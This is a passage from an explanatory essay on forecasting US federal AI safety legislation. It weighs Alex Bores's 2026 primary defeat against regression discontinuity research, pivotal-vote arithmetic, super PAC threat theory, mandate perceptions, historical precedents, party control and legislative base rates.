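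In *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects*, Eggers, Fowler and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in more than 40,000 close races, including House races in other periods, American statewide, state legislative and mayoral races, and elections in nine other countries. They did not find it in any other setting. They also found that the differences in money and experience disappeared once they accounted for which party had held the seat, so the many warning signs in the House data amount to a single warning sign.

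They suggested that the House pattern might be a coincidence. In postwar House races decided by less than half a point, Democrats won 59 and lost 54. Democrats had previously held almost 60 percent of the seats they narrowly won and only 25 percent of those they narrowly lost, so the party that already held the seat won about 75 of the 113 races. If each race were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. Even if researchers looked at 20 kinds of election, the chance of such a split appearing in any of them would be at most about 2 percent. Coincidence is possible, but I would not rely on it, and Lee's estimate for the House is probably too high.

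The finding about whether voters affect or elect policies is better supported. Most of the races it relies on were decided by more than half a point, and the 47.6-point gap between the parties is far too large to come from a few unusual races. Lee and colleagues also checked the voting records of the districts' previous representatives, which a later election cannot have changed. They found a gap of only 3.5 points, well within the range of chance.

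#### Elections that a lottery decided

Finland's municipal elections offer a more direct test because officials draw lots when candidates tie for the last seat. *When does regression discontinuity design work?* (Hyytinen, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2018) compares these lotteries with the usual method, regression discontinuity, applied to the same elections. In the lotteries, winning a seat gave a candidate no personal advantage in the next election. The usual method showed a moderate, statistically significant advantage that apparently did not exist.

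*Does Regression Discontinuity Design Work?*, an earlier version of the research presented by Tukiainen, covered 198,121 candidates and 1,351 results decided by lot. The regression discontinuity estimates erred mainly because the bandwidth was too wide. They matched the lotteries when the bandwidth was much narrower, which kept the comparison close to the threshold, or when the bias was corrected. The standard validity tests did not reveal the problem, so an estimate can pass every routine check and still be wrong by enough to matter.

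#### Too few races

A narrow bandwidth leaves few races to compare, and small samples can produce exaggerated findings. Suppose the true effect of electing some type of candidate is 1 point, and chance typically throws the estimate off by 2 points. An estimate then has to reach about 4 points to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, most published estimates will be at least about four times the true effect.

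Drew Stommes, P. M. Aronow and Fredrik Sävje investigated this in 2023 by collecting every result obtained with the method and published in leading political science journals between 2009 and 2018. The estimates clustered just past the threshold for statistical significance. Most of the studies had too little data to detect anything but large effects, and many researchers had used methods that understated their uncertainty. Stommes and colleagues concluded that many published effects may be exaggerated.

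An extreme case is the claim that winning a close election makes American governors live 5 to 10 years longer. The result was statistically significant, but Gelman rejected it in *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), partly on common sense. A forecaster who sees a large effect estimated from a few dozen close races should shrink the estimate considerably before using it.

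### Isolating one trait of the winner

More than 100 published articles study the effects of a winner's traits, such as gender or profession, by comparing places that narrowly elected politicians with different traits (Marshall 2024, *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*). Researchers could use the same design to study whether electing supporters of AI regulation leads to more AI regulation.

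Close races can mislead because a candidate whose views lose votes needs other strengths to keep the race close. Suppose supporting AI regulation loses a candidate 2 points. A supporter who ties with an opponent must make up those points in some other way, perhaps by being a better speaker or a more experienced legislator. If supporters who barely win go on to pass more AI bills, the cause could be their experience rather than their views. Marshall calls these offsetting strengths "compensating differentials" and proved that the method measures the combined effect of the trait and all of them. Adding more races does not help, since the offsetting strengths are present in every close race where the trait changes votes.

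*Seeing like a district*, a later article on the same designs, agrees that they do not separate one characteristic of a politician from the others. It argues that they can still show what happens when a district elects a certain type of politician, along with the other characteristics that type usually has.

Separating the effect of a candidate's views from the effect of their other traits matters less to someone forecasting after one race than to a scientist. If Bores had won, Congress would have gained his views, technical background, reputation and contacts together, so the forecaster needs to estimate their combined effect. It would be a mistake to apply the average effect of narrowly elected supporters of regulation to a candidate who shares their views but lacks their other strengths.

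### Whether donors gain when their candidate wins

An election might also change policy through the winner's donors. If companies profit when a candidate they supported wins, they are presumably getting something from the government in return.

Pat Akey, a finance researcher, studied close special elections to Congress in a 2015 paper. Shares of companies that had donated to the winner did about 3 percent better after the election than shares of companies that had donated to the loser. The difference was especially large when the winner sat on a powerful committee, such as one responsible for spending or taxation. For a company worth $100 billion, 3 percent is $3 billion, while the contributions were a few thousand dollars.

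In 2020, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested the claim on far more elections. They used close races and tracked how share prices moved as a candidate's chances changed during the campaign. They found no benefit to donors and could rule out an average gain of more than about 0.3 percent of a company's value, a tenth of Akey's estimate.

The later result is more believable. Special elections are rare, and Stommes and colleagues warned about surprisingly large effects from small samples. But neither paper shows how much AI companies could gain. A company's political action committee may give a candidate only $5,000 per election, while the AI groups spent millions on single races through super PACs. A gain of 0.3 percent would also be worth a great deal to a very large company. Still, the evidence suggests that a forecaster shouldn't assume the industry will get the policies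 it wants when a candidate it backed wins.

### How often one House vote is pivotal

Electing Bores instead of Lasher would have mattered most directly in a vote that Congress decided by one member. In May 2025, for example, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and any one supporter could have blocked it by voting no.

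Even that vote was less fragile than it looks. One Republican voted "present" and two others missed the vote, so the leaders had some votes in reserve. House leaders count votes in advance and rarely bring up a bill they expect to lose. This is one reason, as Caughey and Sekhon note, that bills that barely pass the House are more common than bills that barely fail. If one member's vote flips, the leaders can often still pass the bill by persuading someone else. The Senate then removed the AI provision by 99 votes to 1, so the one-vote victory in the House did not change state AI laws.

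A rough calculation shows how small the effect is for the sample question. If all 435 members vote, a member is pivotal only when the other 434 split 217 to 217. Suppose the forecaster considers 120 possible totals of yes votes among those 434 equally likely, including 217. The chance of a tie is then 1 in 120, or 0.8 percent. The two candidates must also disagree about the bill, and 5 percent is a generous estimate of that chance for Bores and Lasher. The bill must also reach the floor, and the other chamber and the president must complete the process. Suppose the chance of all that is 20 percent.

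0.8% × 5% × 20% ≈ 0.008 percentage points

The next table shows the same calculation for general elections, where the candidates belong to different parties. The calculation assumes a 30 percent chance that they disagree on an AI safety bill, which would be lower than for most bills because members of both parties say they want rules. For the Senate, it also assumes 40 possible vote totals around the 60 votes that most bills need.

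| Contest | Chance that one vote decides | Chance that the candidates disagree | Most that the seat's vote could move the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| House primary in a safe district | 0.8% | 5% | 0.008 points |
| House general election | 0.8% | 30% | 0.05 points |
| Senate general election | 2.5% | 30% | 0.15 points |

All the inputs are guesses, but changing them still leaves the vote itself with little effect. If the chance that Bores and Lasher would disagree were 50 percent instead of 5, the effect would still be less than a tenth of a point. Because the statute needs support from both parties, a large House majority is also more likely than a narrow one.

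A primary in a safe district cannot change which party controls the House. A general election that did would have a much larger effect, because the majority chooses which bills reach the floor.

### The case that one expert member matters

Besides voting, members of Congress draft bills, question witnesses, negotiate amendments and advise colleagues who don't know the subject. The best argument that Bores's defeat mattered is that he would have done these things unusually well.

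Internet law offers a precedent. In 1995 two House members, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote the provision now known as Section 230, which protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. The House adopted it by 420 votes to 4, so neither man's vote was pivotal, but the text they drafted shaped the internet for decades. Research that measures only roll-call votes would have missed that influence.

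AI safety has some of the same features. It is technical, most members have no settled view on it, and the parties have not yet taken firm opposing positions. Members voting on an unfamiliar subject often follow a colleague they trust. Congress also tends to pass new rules inside large bills, and the leaders assembling one may accept language that someone has already drafted and negotiated. A member who had sponsored a state AI safety law, knew the industry's objections and could explain the details would have an advantage in both situations.

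There are also good reasons to keep the estimate small. Cox had been in the House for six years when he and Wyden wrote their provision, and Wyden for fourteen. A new member has little seniority and is unlikely to get a seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the relevant law. The House also had other experts in 2024, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who studied computer science, led its bipartisan task force on AI. A member elected in 2026 has only twelve months before the sample question closes.

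The effect of electing Lasher instead of Bores is only the difference between what the two men would achieve in Congress. Lasher could also champion a bill like the RAISE Act there if he chose to.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI safety bill becomes a serious prospect but not a certainty, so that a skilled advocate could make the difference. Suppose also that, in that case, having Bores in the House instead of Lasher would raise the bill's chance of passing by 2 to 5 percentage points. Electing Bores would then raise the overall forecast by 0.6 to 1.5 points (0.30 × 2 to 0.30 × 5). One point is a reasonable central estimate. That is more than 100 times the effect of his vote, though much harder to check.

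If the statute is 1 percentage point more likely with Bores in Congress than with Lasher, and Bores had a 30 percent chance of winning before the primary, his victory would have raised the forecast for the statute by 0.7 points, and his defeat lowers it by 0.3. A forecaster who wants a much larger update on these grounds should be able to name the committee, bill or negotiation where Congress would have succeeded with Bores and will now fail with Lasher.

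## How other politicians read the result

Lasher's victory revealed little about voters and put someone in Congress whose views on AI resemble Bores's. The race could still affect AI law, because other politicians react to what they think it showed. A House member who believes, even wrongly, that Bores lost because of his AI safety law may decide not to sponsor one. To estimate this effect, a forecaster has to predict how legislators will interpret the result and how long they will act on that interpretation.

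In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman argued that Leading the Future was counting on other legislators to misinterpret Bores's defeat. Bores was an underdog and would probably lose whatever the group did, but by attacking him, it could take credit for his loss and make them afraid of the same treatment. Smith, the Bores volunteer, thought super PACs did this routinely. A group can easily look powerful this way even if its advertisements have no effect. If it attacks three candidates who each have a 20 percent chance of winning, all three will lose about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

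Legislators who understood this would learn almost nothing from another underdog's defeat, but Neyman expected legislators in general to overreact. Even a narrow Bores win would make the group look weak, while a narrow loss would make it look dangerous.

One reader objected that politicians and their advisers have strong incentives to judge the effect of such money correctly, so the plan depends on many of them making the same mistake. This is a good objection, but a legislator doesn't have to be very wrong for the threat to work. Suppose a member thinks that sponsoring an AI safety bill has a 10 percent chance of provoking an attack, and that an attack would lower her chance of re-election by 3 points. By her estimate, sponsoring the bill lowers her chance of re-election by 0.3 points. This is a tiny loss, but she may expect to gain even less, since few voters choose a candidate because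 of AI. Another comment on the post pointed out that attack advertisements are also unpleasant for the target whether or not they change votes.

### Influence without spending

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, worked out how a threat to spend money can change policy even if nobody spends it. Federal protection was worth about $1 billion to the American sugar industry in 1998, but the industry's political committees and donors gave only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Chamon and Kaplan started from the puzzle of why such valuable favors would cost so little if donations buy them.

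The model has two candidates and one interest group that wants a policy voters dislike. A candidate who supports the policy loses votes, and campaign spending wins votes, so the loss can be measured as the dollars needed to win those votes back. The group moves first, telling each candidate how much it will give her and her opponent if she supports the policy, and how much if she doesn't.

Suppose the group offers the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so she will accept any amount of support that costs her less than $12,000 worth of votes. The weaker candidate faces a smaller threat. The group is already giving her opponent $2,000, so if she refuses, her opponent gains only $8,000 more. In general,

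support from a candidate = size of the threat + gift to her − gift to her opponent

The group gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000, but the threat alone would have produced the same total, $10,000 worth from each candidate. A gift shifts support from the weaker candidate to the stronger one, which is worth paying for only when the stronger candidate is very likely to win. The model therefore predicts that such groups will give to safe candidates, rely on threats in close races and never give to both sides of the same race.

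Chamon and Kaplan theorize that interest groups influence candidates by threatening to fund their opponents. In donations to House candidates from 1984 to 1990, they found that groups that divided their money between the parties gave mostly to candidates who won easily, and very rarely to both candidates in one race. Giving to likely winners is weak evidence for the theory, because a group that only wanted access to future members would do the same. Giving to only one candidate in a race is better evidence, because most earlier models predicted gifts to both. Their evidence that groups make such threats is only anecdotal.

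The theory suggests that spending totals are a poor measure of an AI group's influence. A group can use the same reserve to threaten many candidates, as long as few of them defy it. In the sugar example, 11 committees had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that each could legally give one candidate. Together they could threaten to give $110,000 to every House winner's opponent. Over 435 seats, those threats total $48 million, about 40 times what the industry's committees gave to House candidates. Super PACs have no such limit, so an AI group with $20 million left over could threaten to spend the whole sum against any member.

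In the model, candidates always believe the threat, so the group never has to carry it out. Leading the Future was a new group, and nobody knew whether it would spend millions against a candidate or whether the spending would work. Attacking Bores could have been a way to establish both. It then mattered to other legislators whether the attack cost him votes, whether Leading the Future would pay for another one, and whether someone else would pay to defend the next target.

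### Perceived mandates

Politicians misread elections for reasons other than money. A mandate is an instruction that voters supposedly give the winner to carry out particular policies. Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, called the presidential mandate a myth. An election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate the largest group of voters preferred, but not why.

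Even landslides reveal little about which policies voters want. Lyndon Johnson won by a huge margin in 1964, as did Richard Nixon in 1972, but no more than 21 percent of survey respondents gave any one policy as a reason for liking either man or his party. After Ronald Reagan won in 1980 with 50.9 percent of the vote, his running mate claimed a mandate for a long list of goals, though many Reagan voters cared more about removing Jimmy Carter. Dahl granted that surveys can help explain why people voted as they did, but the analysis comes after politicians have announced what the election meant. The first detailed survey study of a presidential election, for example, covered 1940 and came out in 1948.

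#### How an explanation wins

The political scientist Marjorie Hershey counted more than 80 newspaper explanations of Reagan's 1984 landslide in the first weeks after the election and only about 10 two months later, according to Pacific Standard's *Explaining an Election, 1984 Edition*. Political scientists consider the economy's recent 7 percent growth the main reason for the victory, but the explanations that lasted were mostly about the candidates' personalities and the Democrats' mistakes, such as Walter Mondale's pledge to raise taxes.

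Democrats who wanted the party to pay less attention to racial minorities and more to white Southerners had an interest in these explanations, and they blamed the defeat on "special interests". This questionable explanation of one election led the party to change how it chose its candidates, giving more weight to Super Tuesday, a set of early primaries mostly in Southern states.

Thomas and Baas (2007), in *The Mutable Mandate*, checked whether explanations of George W. Bush's re-election in 2004 narrowed in the same way. Soon after his second inauguration, they asked 40 people, mostly political science students, to rank 35 statements about why he had won. They found eight explanations. Liberal Democrats blamed ignorant voters, and conservative Republicans held the opposite view. A second round six months later only partly supported the idea that people settle on one account. In a polarized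 country, each party may keep its own explanation.

An explanation of an election can affect policy even if researchers later refute it. In 1980, pundits decided that the country had moved to the right, and Congress passed much of Reagan's economic program in 1981. Thomas and Baas note that by the time survey research showed that dissatisfaction with Carter had mattered more, the program was already law. Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, said in 1981 that the record showed no mandate, adding, "But Congress thinks there was and it's reacting in that manner."

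#### How far Congress moves

In *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005) measured such reactions in every Congress elected from 1960 to 1998. They compared how liberal each member's early votes were with the member's average for the first year of the session. A member counted as reacting if the early votes were more than one standard deviation from that average, in the direction of the party the election had favored.

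Good Authority, a political science site, describes related work by the same researchers on press coverage of elections from 1960 to 1996. Only three of these elections produced a consensus that voters had given a mandate, and all three were unusually one-sided and surprised election-night commentators.

| Election | Party favored | Members of Congress who reacted | Press consensus on a mandate |
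|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Democrats | 78 | yes |
| 1974 | Democrats | 204 | no |
| 1980 | Republicans | 257 | yes |
| 1982 | Democrats | 257 | no |
| 1984 | Republicans | 74 | no |
| 1986 | Democrats | 213 | no |
| 1994 | Republicans | 162 | yes |
| 1996 | Democrats | 47 | no |

The number of members who reacted did not closely match whether the press saw a mandate. As many members reacted in 1982, when the press saw no mandate, as in 1980, when it did. The low count for 1964 may partly reflect the method, because members who changed for the whole year would also shift their average and might not count as reacting.

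Members reacted most to evidence of national change, and less to losing votes in their own districts. Grossback and colleagues estimated that a gain of about 45 more seats by the favored party made 36 more members react, and a change in the party holding the presidency added about 40. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers used nine variables to explain only 20 elections. But it makes sense that a member would worry more about a national swing than about one colleague's race.

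*Congressional Response to Mandate Elections* (Peterson, Grossback and colleagues, 2003) found that members of Congress gradually returned to their usual voting after a mandate election. *Electoral Mandates in American Politics* (Grossback, Peterson and Stimson, 2007) describes bursts of activity that "run for some months and then cease". Laws that Congress passes during a burst can still last for decades. The New York Times' *The Elusive Mandate for Republicans* gives Medicare in 1965 and the income tax cuts of 1981 as examples. In both cases, members of the losing party shared the winners' interpretation of the election and helped pass the law.

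By these standards, the New York primary could not have produced a mandate. No seat changed parties, the favorite won, and the two AI camps never agreed on what had happened. The midterms of November 2026 more plausibly produced one, since Democrats gained nearly everywhere and won in states like South Carolina. If members of both parties decide that voters were demanding AI regulation, the effect should be strongest in the first half of 2027. A forecaster who raises the chance of the statute for this reason should lower it again if Congress has done nothing by that summer.

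### Four races that seemed to decide a policy

An election for a single seat can still strongly affect what politicians expect. People treated the races of Harris Wofford, Scott Brown, Eric Cantor and Sherrod Brown as verdicts on a national policy.

#### Harris Wofford and health reform, 1991

In November 1991 Pennsylvania held a special Senate election. Harris Wofford, a little-known Democrat whom the governor had appointed to the vacant seat, trailed Dick Thornburgh, a former governor and US attorney general, by more than 40 points in early polls. Wofford campaigned on national health insurance and won by 10 points. Many politicians concluded that voters wanted health reform and that it would soon come. President George H. W. Bush offered his own plan three months later, and Bill Clinton made the issue central to his 1992 campaign and his first term.

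Clinton's plan failed without a vote on passage in either house. Democratic leaders gave up on it in September 1994, and Wofford lost his seat that November. The race probably helped push health care onto the national agenda, though a recession and fast-rising medical costs did too. Someone forecasting whether a universal coverage law would pass by the end of 1994 would have been wrong to raise the probability much because of the race. Opponents still had two years to organize after Clinton's election, and a party can lack the votes for a particular solution even when politicians agree there is a problem.

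#### Scott Brown and the Affordable Care Act, 2010

In January 2010 Scott Brown, a Republican, won the Massachusetts Senate seat that Ted Kennedy had held for decades. He had promised to be the 41st vote against President Obama's health care bill, and his victory left Democrats without the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster. Commentators declared the bill dead, and some Democrats wanted to replace it with something smaller. Obama signed the bill into law nine weeks after the election.

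Here the forecast had a good reason to fall, because the seat itself was pivotal. But the Senate had already passed its version of the bill in December, so the House could send it to the president without another Senate vote. The House did so by 219 votes to 212, and Congress made some changes in a separate bill that needed only a simple majority. A forecaster who considered only the Senate would have missed this route and been almost certain that the bill would fail. Party leaders wanted the law badly enough to find another route, and most House Democrats had already voted for a similar bill and would face attacks for it anyway. Brown's win may have revealed real opposition to the law, but Congress still passed it.

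#### Eric Cantor and immigration reform, 2014

Eric Cantor, the second-ranking Republican in the House, lost his Virginia primary in June 2014 to Dave Brat, an economics professor who had accused him of supporting amnesty for illegal immigrants. Cantor's pollster had found him 34 points ahead. Commentators said the result had killed immigration reform. By the end of the month, Obama had announced that the House would not vote on it that year, and it never did.

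The forecast was correct, but Cantor's defeat may have had little to do with the failure of immigration reform. The Senate had passed an immigration bill a year earlier, and House leaders had refused to bring it up. If the chance of passage was already 10 percent, the defeat could have lowered it by at most 10 points. A rise in the number of children crossing the border alone that summer also made reform harder. The defeat was hard to read as a referendum on immigration, because on the same day the South Carolina senator Lindsey Graham, who helped write the bill, beat six primary challengers and avoided a runoff. Cantor had not supported the Senate bill. Many of his constituents thought he had neglected the district, which is probably at least as good an explanation for his loss.

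#### Katie Porter, Sherrod Brown and crypto, 2024

The most relevant precedent is Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied. In 2024, Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, $2 million against Jamaal Bowman in a New York House primary and $40 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. All three lost. Piper (2026) writes in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that this probably made many other candidates very hesitant to propose strict crypto rules. Smith credits this strategy for Congress's friendliness to the industry. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which created a legal framework the industry wanted for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

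The three defeats are weak evidence that Fairshake could hurt candidates it opposed. Porter was already behind Adam Schiff, who had far more money, and a pro-Israel super PAC spent over $14 million against Bowman. If Porter had a 10 percent chance of winning without Fairshake's money, Bowman 15 percent and Brown 45 percent, all three would lose about 42 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.55). If the money cut their chances to 5, 8 and 35 percent, all three would lose about 57 percent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35.

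The law that followed also has a simpler explanation. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Donald Trump had campaigned as a friend of crypto. Brown would have lost his position as chair of the Senate Banking Committee even if he had been re-elected, because Republicans would still have had the majority.

Votes by House Democrats are a better test of whether the defeats frightened anyone. In May 2024, before Brown's defeat, 71 of them supported a bill to create looser rules for crypto markets. In July 2025, after his defeat, 78 supported a similar bill. This small increase is consistent with Brown's defeat changing few minds. But the first vote came two months after Porter's defeat, so some members may already have been afraid. The count would also leave out members who stay silent or weaken a bill in committee.

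### What politicians may have learned from the AI races

#### Before the New York primary

The main evidence that Leading the Future frightened legislators comes from Neyman, who wrote in April 2026 that friends working on AI policy in Washington had told him that members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions and that the group's strategy was working. This is secondhand, the friends are anonymous, and the post asked readers to donate to Bores, whose election would seem more valuable if Congress was afraid. But the claim is plausible. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress and whose interest is opposite to Neyman's, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send other politicians a signal. Leading the Future's message was that it would target anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First's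 was that it would support them.

Besides winning Bores favorable coverage, the attacks may have backfired by drawing attention to an industry many voters distrust. Piper argued that this made crypto a poor model for AI, since most voters pay no attention to crypto and a super PAC can attack a candidate over it without starting a public argument. The difference is a good reason to expect the threat to weaken as AI becomes more important to voters. But voters still ranked AI low, even though Rogelberg reports that it had risen faster than any other issue. Piper also published the article the day before Bores lost, too early to know what politicians would conclude from the result.

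#### After Bores lost

Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, published later that week, collected the first explanations of the result. Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, said politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future. Kovacevich answered that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Leading the Future's election-night statement did not mention Bores.

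Carson needs donors to believe that their money was well spent, and Calvin wants legislators to feel safe supporting laws like the RAISE Act. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the conservation of expected evidence. If a Bores victory would have made Leading the Future look weak, as Neyman expected, his defeat should have made it look at least slightly stronger. Calvin could still be right that the group ended the race weaker than it began, because rival groups had spent more than $18 million defending Bores. But most of that spending was public before the vote, so a careful legislator would have lowered her estimate of the group's strength as the spending became known, then raised it a little when Bores lost.

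Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher also wanted a moratorium on data centers. OpenAI had its own reason to criticize the group because it had been distancing itself from it, which Politico says Carson attributed to pressure from his network. OpenAI had also begun to support stronger state safety laws and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, and the White House had become more interested in regulating them. These changes came before the vote, so a forecaster should not count them as effects of the result.

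The article's most useful detail comes from a person familiar with the group's strategy, who said it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. Two days after the primary, the group announced $600,000 to support Jay Feely, a Republican House candidate in Arizona. The anonymous source may have been wrong or may have wanted to calm critics, but that fall the group focused on safe seats and left money unspent, which fits the claim.

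That could mean Leading the Future had become less willing to attack candidates. But by Chamon and Kaplan's theory, a group whose threats work would also have money left over and few enemies to attack. To tell the two apart, a forecaster could check whether legislators who had avoided AI safety before June start sponsoring strict bills. If several do, the threat has probably weakened. Carson said he would welcome another fight like the one over Bores, and members may now expect Public First to defend them. But Public First cannot afford to spend $12 million on each of them, and most would get much less attention than Bores did.

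#### After November

The midterms gave legislators new reasons to doubt that industry money could decide elections. After 2024, Fairshake had cited a 91 percent win rate and said that "the voters last year were clear". According to White, it lost three of the four competitive general elections in which it spent in 2026. Brown, the best-known candidate it had helped defeat, returned to the Senate. White argues that much of the industry's leverage came from a fear of its dominance that is now much weaker. As a longtime critic of crypto, White has reason to emphasize its defeats, but the race results are easy to check.

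The national swing explains much of Brown's return, but legislators who took his 2024 defeat as proof of Fairshake's power are likely to see his victory as a sign that it is weak. Members considering an AI bill in 2027 will probably be less afraid than they were in early 2026. But they may remember that $64 million went into the race against Brown, and prefer to avoid a race like that even if they expect to win.

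#### The size of this effect

For the sample question, assume, as before, a 30 percent chance that an AI safety bill becomes a serious prospect. Suppose that a narrow Bores win would have encouraged enough members to make such a bill 5 points more likely to pass than after a narrow loss. The reaction of other politicians to a win would then add 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points to the forecast, somewhat more than the 1 point from having Bores himself in Congress. Because he had a 30 percent chance of winning, his defeat lowers the forecast by 0.30 × 1.5, or about half a point.

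The 5-point estimate is a guess, but there are good reasons not to raise it. Politicians heard contradictory explanations of the primary from the start, reactions to elections usually fade within months, and the midterms have since given Congress a much larger result to interpret.

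## Slower indicators of where AI policy is going

By December 2026, forecasters of AI law had much better evidence than a Manhattan primary. Structural indicators are slow-changing measures relevant to policy, such as which party controls Congress, what the public wants and which laws are already in force. They get less attention than elections because they rarely change in a single night. For the sample question, they deserve more weight than any one race, though a sudden crisis can occasionally change all of them.

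### Party control and veto points

Party control determines who chooses which bills get a vote. Veto points are the stages at which someone can still stop a bill. For a federal statute, they include each house of Congress, the Senate filibuster and the president.

In November Democrats took both houses of Congress from the Republicans. By 4 December they had won 260 House seats, with two races uncalled (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). That leaves 173 Republicans. Both uncalled races are in Louisiana and go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats, counting two independents who sit with them.

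Democrats still cannot pass most laws alone. Senators can filibuster a bill, which prevents a vote unless 60 of them agree to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026) sets out this arithmetic for the new Congress. The next table updates the arithmetic with the latest House count and compares the new Congress with the one elected in 2024. It assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

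| Stage | Votes needed | Republicans needed, 2025–26 | Republicans needed, 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 3 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Override a veto, Senate | 67 | 20 | 11 |
| Override a veto, House | 290 | 75 | 30 |

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why the lower rows matter so much. Senators can be ranked from 1 to 100, starting with the one who most wants strict AI rules. A bill that makes the rules stricter needs the 60th senator's vote to end a filibuster. If the president opposes the bill, it needs the votes of the 67th senator and the corresponding House member to override a veto. Krehbiel called these members pivots. If a pivot whose vote the bill needs prefers the current law, that law survives, even if a clear majority wants change. Krehbiel used the term "gridlock interval" for the range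 of existing policies that no bill can replace.

Policy can leave that range when an election replaces the pivots. In November the filibuster pivot moved from the 13th most sympathetic Republican senator to the 4th, and the veto pivot moved from the 20th to the 11th. Policy can also leave the range when events change the effect of existing law. Having no federal safety duties for AI developers was a mild policy when models could barely write a paragraph, but it is much more extreme when they can break into computer systems. The same senator may therefore now prefer a bill she would once have rejected.

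Party control has a mixed record as a predictor of how much Congress passes. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted major laws from 1946 to 1990 and found that Congress passed almost as many per two-year term under divided government as under unified government, roughly 12 against 13. Sarah Binder later counted the issues on the agenda that Congress failed to resolve and found that failure was more common under divided government. Both results can hold if divided governments face more demands and satisfy a smaller share of them. Mayhew's count is a good reason for forecasters not to assume that nothing will pass under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress.

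The majority's clearest advantage is control of the agenda. Republican leaders can no longer keep an AI bill off the floor, and Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of AI policy. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, adds that Democrats gain leverage in spending negotiations. The government needs spending bills to keep running, so they are a natural place to attach AI rules that might not pass on their own.

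Getting from 60 Senate votes to 67 may be easier for Democrats than it looks. Binder told Stevenson that the concessions needed to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. Twelve Republicans and 56 Democrats would make 68 votes, one more than a veto override requires. But an override would also need about 30 House Republicans, and members who vote for a bill often refuse to override a president of their own party. Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of the vetoes that presidents have returned to it. Its one override in Trump's first term was on an annual defense bill, which members of both parties regarded as essential. An AI provision in such a bill would be much safer from a veto than a separate AI bill.

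Seat counts are least reliable when an issue doesn't follow party lines. Krehbiel's model assumes that legislators fall along a single line, which forecasters usually take to run from left to right. But the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have written an AI safety bill together, and some of the new Democratic senators represent conservative states such as Kansas and South Carolina. Binder described the new caucus as broad, with competing electoral interests. Forecasters who count all 56 Democrats as votes for strict AI rules and all 44 Republicans as votes against them will therefore overestimate both Democratic support and Republican opposition.

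### Base rates

Members of Congress introduced more than 19,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and about 270 of them (roughly 1.4 percent) became law. That rate is a good forecast for a random bill in its first week, but it is far too low for the sample question, because several bills can address the same subject and leaders fold many bills into large packages that count as one law.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) comes closer to the sample question because it tracks issues instead of bills. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of them. When policy did change, it usually changed substantially. They also found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, partly because existing policy already reflects the power of the groups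 that shaped it.

If the chance of change is the same every year, an issue on which 60 percent of policies survive for four years has about a 12 percent chance of change per year. For the 18 months between the New York primary and the end of 2027, the chance is

1 − 0.60^(18/48) ≈ 17 percent

This is close to the 14 percent the forecaster got earlier by assuming one major statute on a technology every ten years, but it is probably a little high for the sample question, because the study counted policy changes in any direction, including those made by agencies.

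The same formula shows that the forecast should fall as time passes without a law. By early December 2026, 13 months remained, and the base rate alone gave about a 13 percent chance of one. Forecasters easily forget this update because no news event prompts it, but over six months without a law it was larger than the update from Alex Bores's defeat.

Social media is a narrower comparison. In *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026), a column for the newsletter Platformer, Casey Newton recalls that Congress spent about four years from 2018 holding angry hearings about social media companies. Despite bipartisan momentum, a 450-page antitrust report and a package of bills, the result was a TikTok ban that nobody enforced. The country still has no comprehensive privacy law, and the Kids Online Safety Act has been stuck since senators introduced it four years ago. Juries and state attorneys general,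 who won a settlement of about $17 billion from Meta, did more to change the companies' behavior.

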